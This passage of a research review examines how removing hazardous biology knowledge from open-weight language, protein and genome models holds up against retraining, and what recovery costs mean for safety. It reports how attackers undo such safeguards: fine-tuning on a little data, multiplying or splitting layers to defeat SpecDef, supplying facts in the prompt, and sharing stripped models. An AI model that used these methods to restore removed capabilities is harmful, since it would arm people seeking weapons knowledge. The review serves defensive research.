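*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) describes LOCUS, a method that tries to make the capability harder to recover without that damage. LOCUS looks for the parts of a model that matter most for a hazardous subject by pairing each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, swapping activations between the two, and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes. In the parts with the largest effect, it removes the directions that distinguish the hazardous questions, except where those directions overlap with general abilities. It then runs 100 steps of unlearning that change only about 1% of the weights in those parts.

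This lowered Qwen3-8B's WMDP biology score from 64.8% to 37.8% and preserved about 96% of the model's general performance, compared with 87% for gradient ascent. Das and Roy then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 100 biology examples.

| Retraining steps | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | Activation-based unlearning | LOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 40.7% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 49.8% | 48.2% | 40.1% |
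| 25 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 55.6% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 62.1% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 58.4% |

The LOCUS model recovered about five times as slowly as the gradient-ascent model. It needed 50 steps to reach about the score that the gradient-ascent model had reached after 10, and 100 steps to reach 58.4%, which the gradient-ascent model passed after roughly 20. After 100 steps, the LOCUS model had regained 76% of its lost score and the gradient-ascent model 99%.

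The LOCUS model's recovery was "delayed rather than prevented", as Das and Roy put it, and they found the same pattern in two smaller models. The LOCUS model was still improving when the test ended, and the gap between its score and the original had halved over the last 50 steps. If the gap kept halving at that rate, the model would be within two points of the original after 200 steps. Das and Roy's 100-step unlearning stage took 11.5 minutes on one processor, so 200 steps of retraining would probably take less than an hour.

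Internal measurements had suggested a more complete removal. A simple classifier trained to read the correct answer from the model's activations often succeeded in the middle layers of the original model and the two baselines, but with LOCUS its accuracy fell to about 31.5%, not far above guessing. Yet fine-tuning on only 100 examples restored most of the score on the subject. Without a reference model never trained on the subject, we can't tell exactly how much of this was relearning, but the classifier had probably missed knowledge that was still in the weights.

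### How the shape of the loss sets the speed of training

Most of these defences try to slow retraining, and Rosati and colleagues asked how far any method can slow it. Their answer starts with curvature, or how sharply the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. A step that is too long for the curvature overshoots and raises the loss, so the direction with the greatest curvature limits the learning rate for all the other directions.

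Suppose the loss depends on two weights, u and v:

loss = (L × u² + v²) / 2

The curvature is L along u and 1 along v. With a learning rate of 1/L, the first step brings u to zero, but each step shrinks v by a fraction 1/L. Halving v takes 7 steps if L is 10 and about 6,900 if L is 10,000.

For a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only slopes is guaranteed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum after about

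steps = √(2 × L × d² / ε) − 1

Here L is the greatest curvature and d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Making L four times as large doubles the number of steps, and so does doubling d. Rosati and colleagues think d offers little protection, because a pretrained model usually starts close to the weights that a new task needs. They also reject trapping the model in a poor local minimum, since such minima are rare, hard to find and easy to escape with a little noise, which leaves increasing the curvature as the remaining option.

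The curvature of a real model is difficult to control directly, but it depends on the weight matrices. Any matrix W can be written as

W = U × Σ × Vᵀ

U and V only rotate or reflect the activations, and Σ stretches them. The stretch factors in Σ are the matrix's singular values, which together form its spectrum. Rosati and colleagues prove that

greatest curvature ≥ s_A × s₁(W) × s_C × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

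where s₁(W) is the largest singular value of a weight matrix, s_A and s_C are singular values of other factors in the calculation, and the cosines measure how well the directions of these factors line up. Unless one of the other terms is zero, a developer can raise the curvature as far as they like by enlarging one singular value.

### SpecDef

Stretching a matrix would normally ruin the model's answers, so Rosati and colleagues add a layer that reverses the effect. Suppose a signal passes through two weights, 2 and 3, which together multiply it by 6. Replacing them with 2,000 and 0.003 gives the same result, but raising the second weight by 0.001 now changes the output by 2 per unit of input instead of 0.002. The model gives the same answers but is far more sensitive to training.

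SpecDef (spectral deformation) multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a constant α, then inserts a new layer after each changed one to cancel the scaling. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes less than 15 seconds. Even with α set to a billion, scores on general tests changed by no more than about one percentage point.

With α at 10,000, every attempt to restore an unlearned Llama model's biology knowledge failed within about 13 steps on average, because the model's predictions of ordinary text collapsed. Muon was the most effective of three optimizers that account for curvature or the structure of the weight matrices. It withstood α = 1,000 but failed in every run at 100,000.

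Smaller values of α can help the attacker. The usual training software adjusts its step sizes automatically, and a moderate increase in curvature can speed up learning. In one test on the 20-billion-parameter model, an unprotected copy took 580 steps to reach the target, while a copy with α = 1,000 took about 16, although at least one run collapsed. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning as effectively as harmful fine-tuning, which removes one of the main reasons to download an open-weight model.

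### The limit on slowing retraining

An attacker who knows about the inserted layers can multiply them into the neighbouring layers and recover the original matrices. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a more general limit that would apply even if a developer hid the change. An attacker can split a matrix that stretches by a large factor into several that each stretch by a small one. For example, three layers in a row that each stretch by 100 can replace one that stretches by 1,000,000 without changing the model's answers.

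In general, if M is the largest singular value in a network of n layers, adding at most (k − 1) × n layers lowers the largest value to

M^(1/k)

The size of the model grows in proportion to k. If training works as long as no singular value exceeds c, the attacker needs

k ≥ log M / log c

With c = 10, k is 6 for a stretch of a million and 9 for a stretch of a billion. The developer can make M a thousand times larger with almost no effort, but the attacker then needs only three more layers for each protected layer. No choice of M makes the attack infeasible, although the added layers use memory and time.

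Experiments support the proof. When SpecDef protected a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adding one layer was enough to restore training at α = 100,000, two at a million and three at a billion. Undoing SpecDef across a whole 360-million-parameter model was harder, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply together. The model had to grow about fourfold at α = 100,000, sixfold at a million and tenfold at ten million, on top of the doubling SpecDef had caused. In the largest case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Someone with enough compute to fine-tune the original model probably has enough to do this too.

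The limit covers any method that leaves a model's answers unchanged and is meant to make retraining arbitrarily slow by raising the curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove that such a method must raise the curvature through the weight matrices, provided that the inputs are bounded and the network's other operations can amplify signals only by a bounded amount. Ordinary language models roughly satisfy these conditions. TAR's training objective rewards slow recovery however it is achieved, so whether the limit covers TAR depends on how TAR resists retraining.

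SAM instead lowers the curvature, which lets an attacker take larger steps. Rosati and colleagues find defences of this kind even easier to defeat. This may be one reason SAM added so little in the other tests.

The proof does not cover distillation into a fresh network, data filtering or confining a capability during training, because these methods aim to keep the knowledge out of the weights, not to slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues dismiss distance as a defence, arguing that a pretrained model starts close to the solution. That fits an unlearned model that still holds most of its knowledge, but it may not fit a model that never learned the subject. Their analysis also excludes attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or distill one.

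## What does it cost to teach a model something it was never trained on?

In tests so far, teaching a model a subject that its developer left out of pretraining has cost between a few cents and roughly $100 in computing time. That is usually more than the cost of undoing unlearning, but a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. These figures exclude the work of finding suitable training material.

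A data-filtered model never learned the missing subject, so a developer who deletes knowledge from a trained model can expect relearning to take at most as much training as teaching the filtered model. A method could exceed that limit only by obstructing training itself, as SpecDef does. The filtered model needs little training because it already has general skills and only has to learn the missing subject.

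### 10,000 steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and left text related to biological weapons out of the training data of some. Their strong filter removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200. A weaker filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let some back in. Every filter they tried took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

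They did not trust ordinary WMDP biology scores, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so they used two stricter versions of the test. In one, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU |
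|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above that, so there was little knowledge to remove or restore.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion tokens used in pretraining. They report that the filtered models resisted this training up to the end of the test, withstanding more than ten times as much of it as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

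Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run takes about 10 hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, and costs about 50 dollars. They conclude that reversing the filter costs less than 100 dollars. By the usual formula, fine-tuning 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 10 hours and 42 dollars on an H100 at the rates used earlier. Pretraining each model took about 15,600 H100-hours, which would cost about 62,000 dollars at the same price.

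O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000 steps as training that the models withstood, which makes 50 dollars a minimum price. Maiwald and colleagues present the same steps as the most training needed to restore the lost performance, which makes 50 dollars a maximum. The difference matters little for the price, because doubling the run would add only another 50 dollars.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology did not improve their scores on the missing subjects. Unlearned models often do regain knowledge from unrelated training, and the same text quickly undid circuit breaking, the method that Che and colleagues tested under the name representation rerouting. This difference is what one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

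Teaching the models false biology did not make them harder to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers to include errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of pretraining. The models seemed to learn the true material slightly more slowly afterwards, but the false papers often raised their test scores, probably by making them familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

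Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests from almost any text, because these tendencies need no precise knowledge.

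### Information in the prompt

A model can get a missing fact from its prompt as well as from fine-tuning. Suppose a filtered model has never read about a certain virus. If someone asks which animal carries it, the model can only guess, but if the prompt includes a paragraph that names the animal, the model can find the name and repeat it. Each layer combines information from earlier tokens, so a fact in the prompt can reach the answer through the activations while the weights stay the same. The weights only need to encode the ability to read, which the model learned from the rest of its training data.

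The filter left this ability intact. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must read a whole passage to predict its last word, the unfiltered model scored 47.1% and the two filtered models scored 47.3% and 54.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use missing knowledge when it was supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text wherever the information comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking together therefore protected a model better than either did alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

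A filtered model can therefore recover single facts without further training. That may give little help to someone with bad intentions, since, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find the right passage can also read it. Their questions tested whether a model could look something up, not whether it could use several unfamiliar papers to plan an experiment, which would take more than reading.

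### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is a crude way to keep a subject out of the training data, because models can learn from fragments in the documents that remain. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the few French phrases in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's abilities in biology and everything else.

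Their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents, so a filter that removed every document with any medical content would remove most of the data. They classified 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore discards harmless text and still leaves medical fragments in other documents.

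Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filtering. With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but never trains to predict them. With removal, a meaningless placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered in each way, and measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text

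For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained without medical tokens ended up predicting medical text no better than an ordinary model would after 1/7,000 as much training. The compute ratio that Roland and colleagues used for GRAM is a similar comparison, but inverted.

The slowdown describes how little the model knows about medicine. It doesn't mean that someone would need 7,000 times as much computation to teach the model medicine. The figure is also uncertain, because it seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the series. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the largest used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest.

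Other tests leave little doubt that the knowledge was missing. The largest filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but showed no visible loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers to health questions were often nonsense. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

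To measure how much training recovery takes, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They did the same with a model that had learned medicine and then unlearned it with RMU. The table gives the amount of text the largest models needed, as a multiple of what the RMU model needed. The last column gives the RMU model's savings, calculated as 1 − 1/multiple, with each filtered model in turn as the never-trained reference.

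| Method | Tokens needed, relative to RMU | RMU's savings against this reference |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | – |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 33% |
| Token masking | 3 | 67% |
| Token removal | 13 | 92% |

The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply within a few training steps. Its starting loss alone would have suggested that it had the least medical knowledge.

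The estimate of how much less training the RMU model needs depends heavily on the reference model. A model trained on filtered documents has still been trained on medical fragments, which give it a head start and make the RMU model's advantage look small. A model trained on no medical tokens is a cleaner reference, and the RMU model needed 92% less training than that one. Shilov and colleagues' figure of 86%, from a filter that removed whole articles on biology and related sciences, falls between these results.

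Filtering was also roughly ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. A developer who filters only the last and most carefully chosen part of the training data would therefore lose most of the benefit.

### Prices for protein models

Maiwald and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how much training a model needs to learn a missing capability, using protein models. They pretrained filtered and unfiltered models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

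The table shows what it took to teach models about viral proteins when they had been trained without any of these proteins or their close relatives. The ranges are there because the models were tested only at intervals.

| Parameters | Operations (× 10¹⁸) | Cost on H100 chips | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | about 0.04% or less |
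| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–$1.50 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 | 0.25–0.42% |

The shares in the last column follow from the number of steps. The largest model had not recovered after 3,000 steps but had done so by the next test, at 5,000. At 262,144 tokens a step, recovery took between 786 million and 1.31 billion tokens:

786 million / 315 billion ≈ 0.25%

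1.31 billion / 315 billion ≈ 0.42%

These are also its shares of the pretraining computation. At the same prices, pretraining the largest model would cost about 19,000 dollars.

Larger models needed more tokens to recover, although Maiwald and colleagues had expected them to need fewer because larger models usually learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster per step, but filtering had left them with a wider gap to close. Unfiltered models get better at viral proteins as they get larger, while filtered ones improve much less. Leaving out all viral proteins raised the loss on them by 0.006 in the smallest model and by 0.173 in the largest.

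The cost also depends on the test. The table covers the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover, while some other groups had caught up by the first test. Restoring the ability to predict how mutations change a protein cost less, at about 16 to 23 dollars for the largest model (4.8 to 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations). These figures are averages, and some recovered models still did worse than the unfiltered ones on individual experiments.

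Retraining the 650-million-parameter model closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in its loss on viral proteins and raised its loss on other proteins by only 0.011 to 0.026, which would hardly matter to someone interested only in viruses.

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved too, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The filtered model had never trained on viral proteins, so this gain shows general skill carrying over to a related subject. It cannot be relearning, as the return of biology knowledge after RMU could be. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead.

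### Partial recovery in a genome model

Evo 2 is an open-weight model, released for real use, that predicts DNA sequences. Its developers used the same method, excluding from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They did this so that the model would not help people design dangerous viruses.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the version with 7 billion parameters on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They withheld some details of their methods for safety. Their main measure was perplexity:

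perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. DNA has four letters, so a model that knows nothing about a sequence should have a perplexity of about 4.

| Model | 110 training genomes | 12 new genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original Evo 2 | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

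The original model was barely better than guessing. Fine-tuning made it much better on the genomes in the training set, but much of that gain could be memorization. On new genomes it improved only a little, and the difference from the control was not statistically significant. The control also did slightly better than the original, perhaps because Black and colleagues had shortened the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, and any further training helped it adapt.

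Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise mutations that help a virus escape antibodies, using a virus absent from all the training data. The score was the probability that a model would rank a random escape mutation above a random non-escape mutation, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing. The model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while an existing tool built for this task scored 0.8. Fine-tuning therefore restored part of the ability, but someone who wanted that ability would have done better with the existing tool.

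Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on species related to one they had held back. After 50 steps, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. The fine-tuning took 0.72 H100-hours and cost about $3. The low cost is not surprising, since closely related viruses have similar genomes.

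Recovery was much harder across a wider evolutionary gap. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, the next larger grouping, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% in one family of viruses. In another family, even 2,000 steps made no significant difference. So someone who wants a model to handle a particular group of viruses would need data on that group or its close relatives.

A longer run, which took 28.9 H100-hours and cost about 116 dollars, improved the model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 is perfect agreement on the ranking. That is still a weak correlation, though it is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter. Wei and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on the activations of the original Evo 2, without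 changing its weights. This predictor did about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, so the filter had evidently not removed every pattern useful for this task.

Neither study could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on all the data, because no such version was available. We therefore can't tell how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored. The protein experiments avoid this problem, so the amount of training they required is easier to interpret.

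### Recovery cost and model size

Two of these studies seem to conflict on the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered ones, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more. Which trend holds affects whether data filtering will protect the largest models better or worse than the small ones in these experiments.

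The most likely explanation is how much text each model received in pretraining. The share is

share = R / D

where R is the number of tokens needed for recovery and D is the number used in pretraining. Rathi and Radford followed a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation, which calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. Their smallest model therefore needed about 1.2 billion tokens and their largest about 36 billion. Maiwald and colleagues used 315 billion tokens at every size. If R rises with model size but less than proportionally, the share falls in the first design and rises in the second.

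The protein results fit this pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model was 20 times the size of the 150-million-parameter model and needed two to five times as many tokens for recovery. With D fixed, the share rose by the same factor. If D had also increased 20-fold, the larger model's share would have been between a tenth and a quarter of the smaller model's.

This calculation assumes that R would stay the same if D changed, which is doubtful. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions widened throughout pretraining, from 0.058 after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000. Models with less pretraining would therefore have had less to recover. To settle the question, someone would have to train filtered models of several sizes both ways.

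The experiments also differ in how they chose fine-tuning settings. Rathi and Radford looked for the settings that restored each model fastest, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same settings at every size. If those settings suited the small models better, the large ones would look harder to retrain than they are. One study also used medical text and the other used proteins, and there is no strong reason to expect the same trend in both.

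In the protein models, the share clearly rises with model size up to 650 million parameters, but it may stop rising after that. The range for the largest model, 0.25 to 0.42%, includes the whole range for the next largest, 0.29 to 0.33%. The result also comes from single training runs, and Maiwald and colleagues tested the largest model at only four points.

Other studies also suggest that the share depends strongly on the amount of pretraining. Shilov and colleagues' strictly filtered model, with 254 million parameters, needed biology text equal to about 2.5% of the Wikipedia text in its full dataset. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* came to about 0.055% of a dataset roughly 150 times as large. The two studies used different definitions of recovery, so this comparison is rough.

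The total matters more than the share to anyone paying for the fine-tuning, and it can rise while the share falls. Even if R were the same at every model size, the computation would grow in proportion to the number of parameters. In the protein experiments R also rose, so the computation increased 32- to 83-fold while the model grew 20-fold.

The language-model experiment might suggest that a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would need 0.05% of that number of tokens for recovery. The computing time would cost about $970 at the rates used above. If recovery took 0.4%, near the top of the range for the largest protein model, it would cost about $7,800. Both figures are extrapolations, since the largest filtered model in any of these experiments had about 7 billion parameters.

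## What recovery cost would make removal a meaningful safeguard for released weights?

Removing a capability is a meaningful safeguard for a released model only if restoring it costs more than the people who would misuse it can afford, and only while they have no cheaper way to get the same capability. No single price meets both conditions for every model. In measurements so far, the computing needed to restore missing knowledge has cost at most about $100, which would stop hardly anyone who has suitable training data and knows how to use it.

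Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers can only hope to make harmful retraining "sufficiently onerous". How onerous it has to be depends on the budget and skills of the person retraining the model, and on what else they could do with the same money.

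### The parts of the cost

The full cost has four parts:

recovery cost = computation + data + skill + testing

Experiments usually measure only the computation needed to recover a capability, which is the easiest part of recovery to buy. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands more. A safeguard that holds for 10,000 steps instead of 100 therefore makes retraining more expensive but not much more difficult.

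O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle. The biology text they used to build their filter came to 24,453 documents, and the WMDP project it belongs to cost more than $200,000. From this they infer that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. The inference is loose because the $200,000 also paid for writing test questions. But WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which may be much harder to put together. O'Brien and colleagues add that the link between the effort put into a dataset and the effect of fine-tuning on it is poorly understood.

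Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who might misuse a language model can't currently fine-tune one. For those who can, a removal that costs more to undo is otherwise not much harder to undo. Fine-tuning also requires less skill as AI systems become better at writing and running code.

After retraining a model, a person still has to test whether the capability has returned, which is easy to overlook. A higher test score can overstate how much usable knowledge the model has regained. Testing is probably a larger part of the work in biology than in computer security, because a programmer can check a program by running it, while a novice in biology can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

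### The cheapest alternative

Nobody has to restore a capability if they can get it more cheaply elsewhere. The protection that a removal gives is therefore

effective barrier = min(recovery cost, cost of the cheapest alternative)

The alternative to restoring a removed capability might be another open-weight model, a specialised program, or time spent with a search engine. Suppose restoring a model's knowledge of a subject would cost $300,000, but a rival developer has published an equally good model with that knowledge intact. The effective barrier is then only the few dollars needed to undo the rival model's safety training.

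Even if there is no rival model, recovering a capability need not cost more than training a new model from scratch, so removal can impose a high cost only if the original model was expensive to train. At the prices used earlier, pretraining the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments would cost about $19,000, and even a perfect removal could not make the capability cost more than that for someone who had the data. The limit for the language models in *Deep Ignorance* would be about $62,000. Such low limits are a particular problem for biology, where developers typically publish the weights of specialised models, which are much smaller than leading language models.

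Rival models also tend to arrive quickly. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading models. Epoch's comparison uses general tests, so the gap for a particular hazardous skill could be longer or shorter.

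If one developer removes a capability and the others don't, the removal may therefore matter for only a few months. If every leading developer removes it, the barrier rises to the recovery cost of whichever model is easiest to restore. Some developer has to go first for the barrier to rise, though each could use the others' inaction as an excuse to wait.

### A worked example

Suppose a model cost $100 million to train, and restoring a filtered subject takes 0.3% as much computation, which is within the range for the largest protein model. Restoring the subject would then cost $300,000 in computing.

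The price will fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If recovery became cheaper at the same rate, it would cost about $23,000 after one year and $1,800 after two. The time until someone with a fixed budget can afford it is

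years of protection = log(recovery cost / budget) / log(yearly fall)

For a small group with $50,000, this gives a wait of log 6 / log 13, or 0.7 years. One person with $1,000 would have to wait a little over two years. A government, or a criminal organisation with $1 million, could pay on the day of release.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the wait for the group with $50,000.

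| Assumption | At release | After 1 year | After 2 years | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $300,000 | $23,000 | $1,800 | 8 months |
| Recovery takes 0.05% of training | $50,000 | $3,800 | $300 | none |
| Training cost $1 billion | $3 million | $231,000 | $17,800 | 19 months |
| Costs fall 4.7-fold a year | $300,000 | $64,000 | $13,600 | 14 months |
| Costs fall 1.5-fold a year | $300,000 | $196,000 | $128,000 | 4 years |
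| Data costs a further $200,000 and gets no cheaper | $500,000 | $223,000 | $202,000 | no end |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the budget and the cost, so making recovery 13 times as expensive adds only one year at Epoch's rate. The rate of decline and the price of data matter more in the long run than the starting price. If data stays too expensive for the group to afford, cheaper computing won't give it access.

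Epoch's rate probably overstates how fast recovery costs fall, because Roodman and Bye measured the price of getting answers from a model, not the price of retraining one. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents a question. Someone who wants to restore a particular published model can't replace it with a smaller one, so they gain only from cheaper computing and better fine-tuning methods.

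Roodman and Bye say that the price of a given score has fallen six times faster than the price of computing. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which is the slow case in the table. But better methods can make costs fall much faster, as *Badllama 3* reported for undoing safety training.

The decline also slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, which would cut the $300,000 to between $30,000 and $60,000 after one year. Estimates in the studies it cites range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold.

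The 13-fold figure is more useful for estimating what the alternatives cost. If newer models can do the same thing for much less, a patient attacker may do better to wait for one than to pay to restore an old model.

### Paying once

A recovery cost above the typical user's budget may not be a meaningful safeguard, because one person can restore the model and publish it, and everyone else then pays almost nothing. People can also split the cost. If 100 people share a bill of $300,000, each pays $3,000.

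Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and shared them. Models with restored weapons knowledge might spread less freely, since publishing one would attract police attention, and a group that had secretly spent $300,000 might prefer to keep the result to itself. But a developer who relies on cost as a safeguard still has to consider how much the richest person willing to share the model could afford.

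### Removal as one safeguard among several

O'Brien and colleagues, Maiwald and colleagues, and Proud and Fram all think current removal methods are not enough on their own, but they draw different lessons from this.

O'Brien and colleagues see data filtering as a useful layer of protection, best combined with others. They also point out that the remaining risk depends on outsiders' resources and goals, which the developer can't control, so published models need monitoring as well.

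The case for removal as a safeguard is strongest against people who are short of data or expertise. There may be many such people, and a safeguard that stops most of them is worth having even if it can't stop a well-funded laboratory. The case is weakest where the relevant text is public and someone has already collected it.

Proud and Fram ask whether removal could support a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. They conclude that unlearning applied after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A developer making such a case would have to show that no retraining within a stated budget would restore the capability, but eight examples restored much of the Perl skill. Their conclusion covers only edits to finished models, and they suggest that confining a subject to removable parts during training might do better. Another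 idea is to break the links between the steps of a dangerous procedure but keep the individual facts, many of which have legitimate uses.

They also write that open-weight models are not yet capable enough for removal to be critical, so developers still have time to test their methods. That is debatable for computer security. In 2026 the UK institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and that the UK institute judged it capable of attacking small, poorly defended company systems by itself once it had initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

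### Controlling the data

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may have to control access to the models or to the data that would restore removed capabilities. Controlling the data could stop even a well-funded attacker, who would have nothing to train on.

One encouraging result is that the protein models became good at predicting a family of viruses mainly by training on that family. When Maiwald and colleagues left only some virus families out of the training data of their 650-million-parameter model, its performance fell mostly on those families and hardly at all on the others. This suggests that the controls Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed on data about the most dangerous pathogens would do little harm to models of other viruses.

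Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, which makes access to them hard to control. Database operators can restrict future downloads, but they can't recall existing copies, just as developers can't recall published weights. Controls would therefore work best for new data, such as measurements of how mutations change a virus.

Related data can also partly replace the missing data. Fine-tuning on non-viral proteins closed 63% of the largest filtered protein model's gap on viral mutations, but only 33% of the gap on a separate set of 16 virus experiments that had no close relatives in the fine-tuning data.

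Controlling access to the model is simpler but means giving up some or all of the benefits of publishing it. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses before making the weights public. O'Brien and colleagues describe another option for models that stay on the developer's servers. Filtered models can use information in their prompts, so a company could train a model without hazardous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for users it trusts. A developer can't restrict access this way after publishing the weights, because anyone can give the model their own documents.

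### Testing the model after determined retraining

A developer can also avoid the question of price. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss when it retrained the model to be as capable as possible and found that it still trailed the closed model o3. The method measures

added risk = ability after the best retraining − ability already available to the attacker

The cost of retraining a released model to recover a hazardous skill matters only if the retrained model would be better at it than what attackers can already use. Suppose a model scores 20 on a test of that skill when released and 55 after determined retraining. If attackers can already use a model that scores 60, the release gives them nothing new, even if the retraining costs $5. If their best alternative scores 40, the release could add 15 points.

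This approach has advantages over counting steps. It covers skills the attacker adds as well as those the developer removed, and it doesn't require guessing anyone's budget. It also doesn't depend on whether the recovered knowledge was relearned or learned for the first time.

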